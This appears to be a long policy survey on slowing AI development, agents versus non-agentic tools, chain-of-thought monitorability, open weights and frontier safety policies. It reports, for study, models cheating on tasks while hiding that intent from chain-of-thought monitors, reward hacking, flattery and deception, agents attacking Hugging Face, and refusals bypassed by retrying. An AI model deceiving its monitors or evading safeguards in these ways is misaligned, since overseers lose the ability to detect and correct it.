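| OpenAI's evolving limits | Until developers reach a safety milestone | Capability of new models | Perplexity and other evaluations; no checker named yet | Improvements after pretraining, deliberately poor scores |
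| Amodei's speed limit | For 60 to 90 days after a large improvement, or longer | Use of the new model to build its successors | Capability tests and inspection of internal use | Many small improvements, the safety exemption, outside help |
| Inference-only chips | For about ten years | Supply of chips that can train models | Governments track factories and register existing chips | Converted chips, hidden stocks, better algorithms |

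None of these proposals works well without some account of where the chips are and what they are used for. An auditor cannot enforce a capability limit if a company can train a better model in an undeclared data centre, or a waiting period if the restricted model is running in one. This is a good reason to begin with compute disclosure. Disclosure is also the easiest proposal to justify to people who doubt that any slowdown is necessary, because a company can disclose its compute without giving any up. The main drawback is that rivals learn something about the company's plans.

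A compute cap and a capability limit also make up for each other's weaknesses. The cap would slow work on reasoning and other improvements after pretraining, which perplexity does not capture. Capability tests would show whether more efficient methods were offsetting the cap, and regulators could then tighten it. Lifland and colleagues recommend adjusting compute shares in this way, using an index of model capabilities that includes some private tests.

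They believe the US government could require companies to slow down now, with almost no preparation. The crudest method would be a temporary pause during which companies had to use all their compute to serve customers. This would leave little room to argue over what counts as research, but it would also stop safety research that needs compute, so they regard it as a stopgap.

Lifland and colleagues would ideally like governments to regulate risk directly, eventually. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum. Companies could then choose the cheapest way to stay below it, for instance by agreeing to use safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient. They concede that the estimates would be subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

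A ceiling on the risk each company may create would need to be set with great care. Under a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, for example, a company that used its full allowance would create a risk of about 11% over a year. Five such companies would together create a risk of about 45%, if their risks were independent.

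## Should developers build autonomous agents or more limited tools?

Most proposals for pacing are meant to delay the kind of AI that companies now build. Developers could also build a different kind. The main alternative to an agent is a tool, which answers a question or does one limited job and leaves people to decide what happens next.

The difference between agents and tools is a matter of degree. *Research*, by LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", or the actions available to a system. A chess program is intelligent and pursues a goal, but it can only move pieces. An email assistant that can send messages has more affordances than one that can only draft them, even if it is no more intelligent.

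Companies want agents because agents can do whole jobs. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, OpenAI and Google aim to build virtual employees that can do practically any job a human can. But a system that works for longer has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges. When OpenAI's staff tried a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and better monitoring.

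### Many services instead of one agent

Early writing on superintelligence mostly imagined a single mind-like system with goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone needed such a system. He observed that AI research and development consists of tasks that AI can automate. Automating them could eventually produce a huge range of specialised services, including one that develops new services on request. Together, these services could do whatever a general agent could do without any single service needing to do it all.

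In an online glossary, Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system with limits on its results, resources and running time. A service can still have very broad knowledge. A superhuman translator would need to understand history, science and engineering, but its only job would be to translate.

Drexler thought that even a superhuman AI adviser could be safe if developers trained it in the right way. If a company rewards the adviser whenever its clients do well, it can score higher by manipulating them into taking the options it favours. If the company instead trains it to predict the results of each option and leaves the choice to the client, persuasion does not improve its score. Drexler warned that competition might still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

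Drexler's design avoids a single agent that has broad goals and rewrites itself. AI could still improve very quickly, but across many separate tools. He accepted that bad actors could misuse the services, that companies could make addictive products with them, and that someone could use them to build a dangerous agent. He also called for more study of how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging. The July attack on Hugging Face makes this a serious concern. It involved agents rather than limited services, but it shows that dividing work among many systems is no protection in itself.

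Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. The difference matters for safety because a company can now make a translation service by giving instructions to a general model that can do thousands of other things. The service's limits come from the instructions, tools and time that the company allows, and whoever controls the model can change those limits.

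### A scientist without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. If someone asked whether a drug would damage the liver, the system would give only a probability and its reasons. It could help human scientists, check the actions that agents propose, and support research on safer superintelligence.

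According to the proposal, much of the danger of current models comes from their training. Imitating human text may teach them human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding answers that people approve of can teach them to flatter or deceive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains a proposed way to avoid both problems.

To avoid imitation, developers would label most text as something that somebody said. "This compound shrinks tumours" might become "the manufacturer claimed on 3 May that this compound shrinks tumours". Whether the compound works would be a separate statement, whose probability the model would have to estimate. The model could then explain the claim by the manufacturer's wish to sell the drug, without treating the claim as true.

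To avoid rewarding manipulation, developers would train the model on a fixed set of data and never favour one version of it because of what happened after people acted on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence invariance". Such a model could predict that publishing a forecast of a bank's collapse would start a run on the bank, but its training would not have rewarded it for starting one.

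A separate program would use the model to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

The central mathematical result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous model:

chance of a dangerous model ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, Bengio and colleagues group all possible models by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous models in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If, for illustration, *R* is one in a million and *C* is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous model is at most one in 10,000. If *C* is 100,000, the limit is 10%, which offers little reassurance.

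The safety case therefore depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, such as judging every step of a dangerous plan to be harmless. They expect *C* to be small because training does not reward causing harm. This is plausible, but they have not measured either number in a working system.

They also limit their claim to hidden goals in the predictor itself. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor. The system might also miss a new kind of hazard that its data gave it no way to recognise. Bengio and colleagues specify what text labelling must achieve but do not provide a finished method.

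### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. It proposes a rule that governments could impose on every developer to "close the gates" to smarter-than-human systems that have all three.

Systems that lack at least one of these properties are already familiar. AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well, but it is narrow and does not act on its predictions. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A simple chatbot can discuss almost anything but responds only when prompted.

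Aguirre would keep AI's general ability at roughly the human level, while people continued to use computers for things computers do better than humans. This would prevent AI from replacing people throughout the economy and eventually taking control. Keep the Future Human concedes that the permitted systems would still pose many risks. A narrow tool for designing viruses, for example, could be catastrophic even without autonomy. Aguirre is open to going further later, with strong safety guarantees and after a global debate.

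He considered the AI systems of the time highly intelligent and general, but limited in autonomy. Companies have since added much of the missing autonomy. His rule might have been easier to introduce then, because it could now require companies to withdraw products that customers rely on.

### Two ways to find a drug

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes systems that generate hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories, process the results and start again. The table compares an agent of this kind with a system like Bengio's, using the example of a team that wants a compound to block a protein involved in a disease.

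| Step | Agent | Non-agentic system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | The team gives it a goal, a budget and access to a laboratory | The team asks which compounds are likely to work safely |
| Choosing compounds | It decides which ones to test | It estimates each compound's chances of working and of being toxic |
| Running a test | It orders materials and controls the equipment | It ranks possible tests, and the team chooses and runs one |
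| Continuing | It interprets the result and begins another round | The team adds the result to the data and asks again |

An AI system can rank tests without having a goal. Suppose two theories about a compound are equally likely. In one test, the first theory predicts a positive result with 90% probability and the second with 10%. A positive result would raise the probability of the first theory from 50% to 90%. In another test, the predictions are 90% and 80%, so a positive result would raise that probability only to 53%. The system can recommend the first test without preferring either outcome. Bengio and colleagues argue that, in scientific discovery, calculations like this can replace agents trained by reinforcement learning.

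An agent could pursue the wrong version of its goal, for instance by picking compounds that only appear to block the protein because they interfere with the test. The non-agentic system is less likely to do this, but someone could still misuse its toxicity estimates to find a poison.

How much keeping people involved slows research depends on how long the experiments take. If each one takes three days and the team needs another day to review the result, 30 rounds take 120 days instead of 90. The extra 30 days matter little when clinical trials take years. But in AI research, where an experiment may take an hour, a one-day review would make each round 25 times as long. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to use agents in the work that speeds up AI development.

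Developers have already built agents that automate parts of scientific research. The AI Scientist, for example, takes research from an idea to a publication. One of its manuscripts passed peer review at a conference workshop in 2025, according to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026). Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, so this result is better evidence that an agent can complete the research process than that it can do excellent research.

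### Replacing workers or helping them

Daron Acemoglu's case for tools does not depend on catastrophic risk. In Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025), he argues that developers should aim for tools that help people rather than for AGI, create new tasks for workers instead of automating old ones, and build more specialised models instead of ever larger general ones. He takes inspiration from J. C. R. Licklider, a computer scientist who in 1960 imagined people and computers thinking in partnership. Acemoglu credits this approach with the computer mouse, hypertext and the internet.

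A hospital could use AI to replace the people who read its scans, or to help nurses diagnose conditions that they now refer to doctors. The first use might save money, but Acemoglu's research suggests that technology raises productivity more, and is more likely to raise wages, when it gives workers new abilities than when it replaces them. He thinks the strategic choices in AI development reinforce one another. AGI requires general models, and a company that expects to match human abilities has little reason to design its products around human workers.

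Acemoglu doubts that markets will correct this. Large technology companies know how to make money from automation and advertising, but not from tools that complement workers. Taxes also fall more heavily on wages than on income from capital, so a firm may gain by replacing a worker with a machine that is no more productive. He wants to reduce this tax imbalance, tax digital advertising, and create a market in which companies pay for the high-quality data that specialised models need.

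In June 2025 he wrote that, apart from coding, general models had produced few applications that seemed particularly useful to businesses. That part of his argument has held up poorly. Anthropic's revenue since then suggests that customers find the models very useful, though coding may account for much of it. His argument about wages doesn't depend on that claim.

The best choice for workers may also differ from the easiest one to control. Scientist AI could put researchers out of work, while an agent could take over a nurse's paperwork and leave more time for patients.

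### Would people stick to tools?

Bengio told TIME that society faces a false choice between building agents and giving up the benefits of AI. He may well be right about drug discovery, where answers are useful on their own. It is harder to see how a tool could replace an agent that is useful because it acts, such as one that repairs a company's software overnight. Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories still favour agents because they promise immediate profits and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

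Drexler expected competition to create little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He thought general agents offered no compelling value, because services could do the same work. But an owner who mainly wants more money might prefer one system that earns it without supervision to a catalogue of services. So far companies have delegated much work to AI, including most of Anthropic's programming, but executives still decide what to build. This is partly what Drexler expected, though it may not last if AI becomes better at those decisions too.

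Mowshowitz is more pessimistic in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He expects people to turn tools into agents by giving them goals, and to remove humans from the process when they no longer contribute anything. Companies that refused would be at a competitive disadvantage. Turning a tool into an agent would take little technical work. A short program could query a question-answering system for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and repeat.

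Bengio and colleagues concede that their guarantees do not stop people from using the predictor inside an agent. They suggest using the predictor to check each proposed action for harm, but this works only as long as the operator leaves the check in place. Even a safe tool therefore needs some control over who can run and modify it.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that it had roughly 40 staff by July 2026. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI.

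LawZero's most immediate goal is a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models, Patriquin reports. LawZero acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is also researching agentic extensions. So even the leading advocates of non-agentic AI expect it to work alongside agents.

Bengio says a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, but LawZero's starting budget was tiny compared with Anthropic's compute commitments. He hopes a successful demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the frontier.

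Bengio has also moved LawZero towards shorter-term goals because he now thinks things could go wrong sooner, as he explains in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. LawZero wants to demonstrate a way of training AI that does not routinely lead to reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a higher score. This is more modest than a safe path to superintelligence, but it should be easier to test.

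### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Companies that build agents must also decide whether to train them in ways that keep their chains of thought readable. A monitor that reads these chains of thought can sometimes catch a model planning to cheat, but careless training can teach the model to leave such plans out.

Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks during reinforcement learning and writes down its intention to cheat in 90 of those cases. If the grader that scores its attempts penalises such statements, the model may partly learn not to cheat and partly learn not to mention it. After training, it might cheat on 80 of 1,000 tasks but state its intention in only ten. A monitor that relied on these statements would record a fall in cheating from 9% to 1%, while the true rate had fallen only from 10% to 8%.

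OpenAI recommended hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders in guidelines published on 29 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would still penalise attempts to exploit the tests, and a live monitor would check for misaligned actions and pause training if necessary. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how a model is used afterwards.

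The rule has been hard to follow. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during training. It shared a draft of its findings with the safety organisation Redwood Research before publishing them. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that companies need practices that reliably prevent such problems before they affect several frontier models.

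Keeping reasoning readable also rules out methods, such as neuralese, that might be more efficient. And because models can increasingly work things out without writing them down, as Pachocki warned, monitorability could decline even if every company followed the rule. Scientist AI would tie its written reasons more closely to its answers, because the probability of each stated reason would feed into the final estimate. But Bengio and colleagues accept that some of such a system's knowledge might never be put into words.

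OpenAI now measures monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, has also agreed to examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its safeguards. Apollo's team will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information from them.

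## Should powerful models be open, and should one project or many build them?

A company can monitor an agent or confine it to a limited job only while the company controls the computers that run it, so it gives up those safeguards when it publishes the model's weights. Having many projects that can build frontier models also spreads control, which makes it harder for any one group to dominate the rest but also harder for anyone to slow down.

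### What a developer can share

In 2016 most leading AI developers published much of their research, and the newly founded OpenAI had put openness in its name. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, asked whether still more openness would be good for the world. He usually meant the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, but he also considered other kinds of openness and reached a different verdict on each:

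| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main long-term concern | Bostrom's tentative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Useful technology spreads faster | Rivals catch up with the leader | Good at first, risky near superintelligence |
| Safety methods | Outsiders can use and improve them | They may reveal how to build better AI | Good if little else leaks |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
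| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals have more reason to cooperate | Few | Generally good |

Bostrom wrote little about sharing data, but he observed that if all developers have the same algorithms, the remaining differences between them come mainly from computing power and data.

Bostrom favoured nearly every kind of openness in the short term. Others can use a finished program at almost no extra cost, so free release spreads the benefits quickly. Over several years the effect is less certain, because a company that has to give away its ideas earns less from research and may do less of it. He therefore thought one laboratory's voluntary decision to publish would probably speed up progress, while a rule forcing every laboratory to publish could speed it up or slow it down.

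### Why openness leaves less room for caution

Bostrom's main long-term worry was that openness would narrow the gap between developers just before one of them built superintelligence. Suppose the leading developer needs six months to build and test a control method after the rest of its system is ready. If it is a year ahead, it can do this work and still finish first. If it is only two months ahead, it has to skip the work or let another developer, who may be less careful, finish first.

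The same applies to safety measures that make a system worse at its job. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept that handicap for a while, but one with close rivals probably could not.

Having more competitors also raises the chance that at least one is reckless. If each developer independently had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance of at least one doing so would be 27% with three developers and 88% with 20. Binding rules could make each developer less likely to do this, but regulators would have more developers to watch.

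Openness also has long-term benefits. It invites outside criticism, which Bostrom thought might help safety research more than capabilities research, because developers get clear feedback about what their systems can do but can more easily fool themselves about safety. It also reduces the chance that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself.

He was less impressed by the idea that many AI systems would keep one another in check. If developers all build on the same published code, their systems may share a flaw. He also warned that a world with many independent powers might be unable to stop someone from using a weapon against which there is no good defence.

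A developer could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing early and becoming secretive later. Bostrom thought openness had smaller drawbacks early on, since most of the information would spread anyway before the final stage. But a developer that keeps the option of becoming secretive has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to favour openness.

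### Present people and future generations

Bostrom's assessment of openness, like the case for delay, depends on whose interests count. Faster progress benefits people now alive, but if future generations count equally, what matters most is whether openness makes extinction more likely.

Suppose openness would bring superintelligence six months sooner, and superintelligence would end ordinary deaths if it went well. Openness could then save the roughly 31 million people who die in six months, or 0.4% of everyone alive. Raising the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points would cancel that benefit, even for someone who cares only about present people. Counting future generations makes the acceptable increase far smaller. So openness is in the present generation's interests only if it adds very little risk or speeds up AI a great deal. Bostrom doubted that it would speed up AI more than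 modestly.

### How far behind open models are

Bostrom was mostly thinking about code and ideas, but the dispute in 2026 is mostly about weights. Published weights do not include the training methods or the computing power needed to build the next model. Releasing weights therefore spreads the use of AI more than the ability to develop it, although a capable model can help its users do AI research.

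The closer open models are to the best closed ones, the more pressure they put on the leading developers. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The previous October it had estimated a lag of three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The scores are too imprecise for a one-month change to mean much. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for example, has a range of 148 to 159.

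The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open and closed models in hacking, where it matters most for safety. Its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 separate tasks that required skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

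AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks by themselves. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used few networks, none with active defenders. It also cautions that the results do not predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps it saw in April from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

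Later evidence suggests that the gap in hacking ability has not kept shrinking. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in tests by AISI and its US counterpart but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities.

These figures partly support Bostrom's argument. If every closed developer stopped for six months to work on safety, open models might overtake closed ones on general ability if open developers kept up their pace. Open developers might slow down, though, because some of their progress may come from distillation, or training on the outputs of stronger models. A single company's closest rivals are usually other closed companies, so open models limit how long the leading companies could pause together more than how long one could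 pause alone.

### Who publishes weights, and why

Epoch AI's data show that the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have openly released many of their best models. American companies have mostly published weaker ones. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5. GPT-5 scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI offered it only through its own servers. Google has published the weights of its Gemma models but not of its main Gemini models.

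Some companies known for open releases now withhold the weights of stronger models. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its servers. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025 but then kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus on its servers. Neither company has necessarily given up open releases.

Bostrom described several commercial reasons for openness. Talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. A company can also give away software to sell services that go with it. These reasons weaken when customers pay for the model itself, which may help explain why companies keep their best models closed.

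Other arguments for openness concern power and security. When Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, he argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that nobody had a monopoly on it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic of this view told The Next Web that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't.

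Both may be right, but about different organisations. Hugging Face has expert staff who can use a new model during an attack, while most hospitals do not. Delangue's company also hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

AISI lists more everyday benefits. A business can run an open model on its own computers without sending private data to the developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model once the business depends on it. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work.

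### Why a release is permanent

An open release is permanent, which protects businesses that use the model from unwanted changes but also prevents the developer from correcting a mistake. When people use a model through a company's servers, the company can watch for misuse, ban a user, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model completely. After an open release, it cannot do any of this for copies running on computers it does not control.

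The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but anyone who has the weights can often train the refusals away. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI got past the refusals without retraining the model, by trying a few more times.

Open models are also cheap to use. AISI estimates that a long run against one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore afford many more attempts, but extra attempts don't help if the model cannot do a crucial step.

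The lag gives defenders some time to prepare. If a closed model can find a new kind of flaw, defenders may have four to seven months to use it before attackers get an equally good open model. This is enough time to repair many programs, but not to install a defence that takes a year. Sometimes defenders get much less time, because programmers often publish a security fix in a program's source code before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

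Access through servers is not fully reversible either, because a company cannot undo an attack that a customer has already carried out or recover stolen weights. Not every open release adds much danger, since people may already have an equally capable model. The first release to make a dangerous ability freely available needs the most scrutiny. A developer could wait some months until defenders are ready and then publish the weights, which would preserve many of the benefits.

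### One Western project

Closed weights leave power with the companies that hold them, so the number of those companies matters. Some people want the United States and its allies to combine their efforts into a single project to build artificial general intelligence. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines what that would change.

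A merger would end the race between Western companies. Forethought thinks the benefit may be smaller than it looks because regulation could also moderate the race and because competition sometimes improves safety. Rival companies inspect one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

Merging Western AI projects into one could widen or narrow the United States' lead over China. Pooling the West's chips might widen it, which would give the United States more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a single large Western project could suffer from bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it harder to stop development at the crucial moment.

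A single project would probably have better security because it would have fewer systems to protect and more help from government specialists, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought thinks the weights would become harder to steal but that China would put more effort into stealing them, so merging projects might do more to keep weights from criminals than from a powerful state.

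The most serious drawback of a single project is that it would concentrate power. Today, if a company secretly trained its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, experts at rival companies would have the skill and motive to expose it. A single project would have no such rivals, would work more closely with the government, and would be under less pressure to sell its best systems to the public. Forethought worries that this could make a coup easier.

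It tentatively concludes that a merger would be a mistake, but stresses that nobody should be confident either way. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater could accept the rest of its analysis and still prefer a single project, if that project really could pause.

Some advocates of a merger think the cost of frontier AI will eventually force one. Forethought replies that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the market equally and each still cover its costs.

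### OpenAI's case for many companies

In November 2026 OpenAI argued for "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed" instead of a race with a single winner. It believes competition speeds up progress, gives customers a choice and helps prevent power from concentrating. It also accepts that countries will compete for the most capable systems because their security and prosperity depend on them.

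OpenAI does not think competition is enough by itself, and wants companies to agree on common standards for superintelligence so that a careful company does not lose ground to a careless one. It cites its own September pause, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage while it did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

The pause shows that a company can be cautious in a close race, but also that doing so puts it at a disadvantage, as Bostrom predicted. OpenAI's case therefore depends on standards that do not yet exist. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in a system that lets it remain independent, but that is no reason to dismiss its point about concentrated power. Forethought makes the same point and has no company to protect.

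### An international laboratory

Another option is for many countries to build AGI together. People often compare this to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where member states share the cost and the results, though CERN has no comparable need for secrecy. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, grants that such a project could be fairer than a national one and more acceptable to rival powers. But he doubts that it could protect its secrets with staff from all over the world, or move as fast as a company.

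Intelsat, which built a global satellite network, is a more commercial model. Its member countries invested in it and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and use of it. The Soviet Union and its allies still set up a rival called Intersputnik. An international AI project would also face competition unless governments agreed to close their other frontier projects.

Forethought later took up this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which is unfinished work that Forethought does not plan to continue. One note in the series, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, bases its design on Intelsat and argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI while making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. This monopoly would need stronger safeguards than a purely Western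 one, because no outside competitor would remain to expose abuses.

### Open global investment

Bostrom's own proposal, which he calls open global investment, would keep AGI development in private companies but let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The companies would follow safety rules set by the country where they are based. That country would promise not to seize them, so foreign investors could trust their shares to keep their value. Bostrom hopes that a rival government with a stake in the leading company would have less reason to race against or sabotage it. The proposal works with one company or several, and he does not say which is better.

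Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project would give the other 95.8% no share. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. Even if every American had an equal share of a national project, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

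The comparison is more informative about ownership than about control. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares for founders and other key parties carry 1,000. If 1% of all shares were special, the holders of those shares would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom intends the numbers only as illustration and wants votes to be widely distributed too. But companies that go public often want to protect their founders' control, so distributing votes widely may be the hardest part of the plan to achieve.

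He also suggests technical protection for foreign investors. A group of countries could each hold a digital key, and the company's data centres would run only while enough of those countries regularly sent a signal. If the host government seized the company, the others could shut down the data centres by withholding their signals. This would make the host's promise more credible, but hackers could try to steal or block the keys. Placing data centres abroad, another of his suggestions, would give thieves more sites to attack.

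Bostrom points out that the present system already resembles his model. In mid-2025, Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still private. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which moved the industry closer to his model. He does not claim to be very confident in the proposal and mainly wants people to compare it with the alternatives.

### How the models compare

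| Model | Racing | Security of weights | Concentration of power | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Strong pressure unless common rules bind everyone | Several targets, with uneven protection | Lowest, if no company gets far ahead | Regulators, courts, customers and rivals |
| One Western project | Less within the West, uncertain with China | Better protection but more determined attackers | Very high | Mainly the host government |
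| International laboratory | Low only if members close rival projects | Difficult with staff from many countries | Shared between states, but high if it has a monopoly | Member governments, which may act slowly |
| Open global investment | Somewhat less between countries, if rivals invest | Depends on how widely the company spreads its data centres | Depends on voting rights and the number of companies | Shareholders and the host government |

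Government ownership does not guarantee public accountability. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. Shareholders do not provide public accountability either, because people without savings have no vote and investors may prefer profit to safety.

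None of the four approaches reliably prevents a race with a country that stays outside it. They differ more clearly in how well they limit the concentration of power, and having several competing companies does this best. That advantage would disappear if one company began to improve its AI so quickly that the others could not catch up. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. This would limit its lead without making the weights public, though each buyer would also have to keep them secure.

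Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each approach matters more than the number of projects. A central project could do only pretraining and safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with private companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, several companies could stay independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Both designs put the most dangerous step under central control and leave the rest to competition.

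The second design is probably the better one to try first. A government that starts with several companies can still merge them if regulation fails, whereas it may be unable to break up a single project that already controls the most capable AI. But it might merge them in a crisis, with no time to design checks on the new project's power. Even people who oppose a single project therefore have a reason to design those checks in advance.

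## How do AI companies decide whether to train or release a model?

Each company that builds frontier models decides for itself whether its next model is safe enough to train or sell. Most leading developers have published rules for making that decision. By February 2025, METR had listed such rules from at least eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

The rules are mostly if-then commitments. Each one specifies a dangerous capability, a test that shows whether a model has it, and the safeguards a company must have before continuing. For example, OpenAI has a threshold for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Once a model reaches it, OpenAI must secure the model against theft, and must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

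According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies plan to test models during training, before release and after release, and their policies set conditions for halting development. Companies can also revise these policies as they learn more about the risks.

If-then commitments let people agree on a rule even when they disagree about the danger. Someone who is sure that no model will ever help build a weapon gives up nothing by accepting a rule that applies only if one does. But the company writes the rule, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

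### From a definition to a restricted release

OpenAI defined a Critical threshold for cyber capability and has since applied it to a product on sale. The company first published its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement.

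Each kind has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it. The company must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

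OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would make the model look less capable than it is. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, asks for deeper tests if it needs them, and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision.

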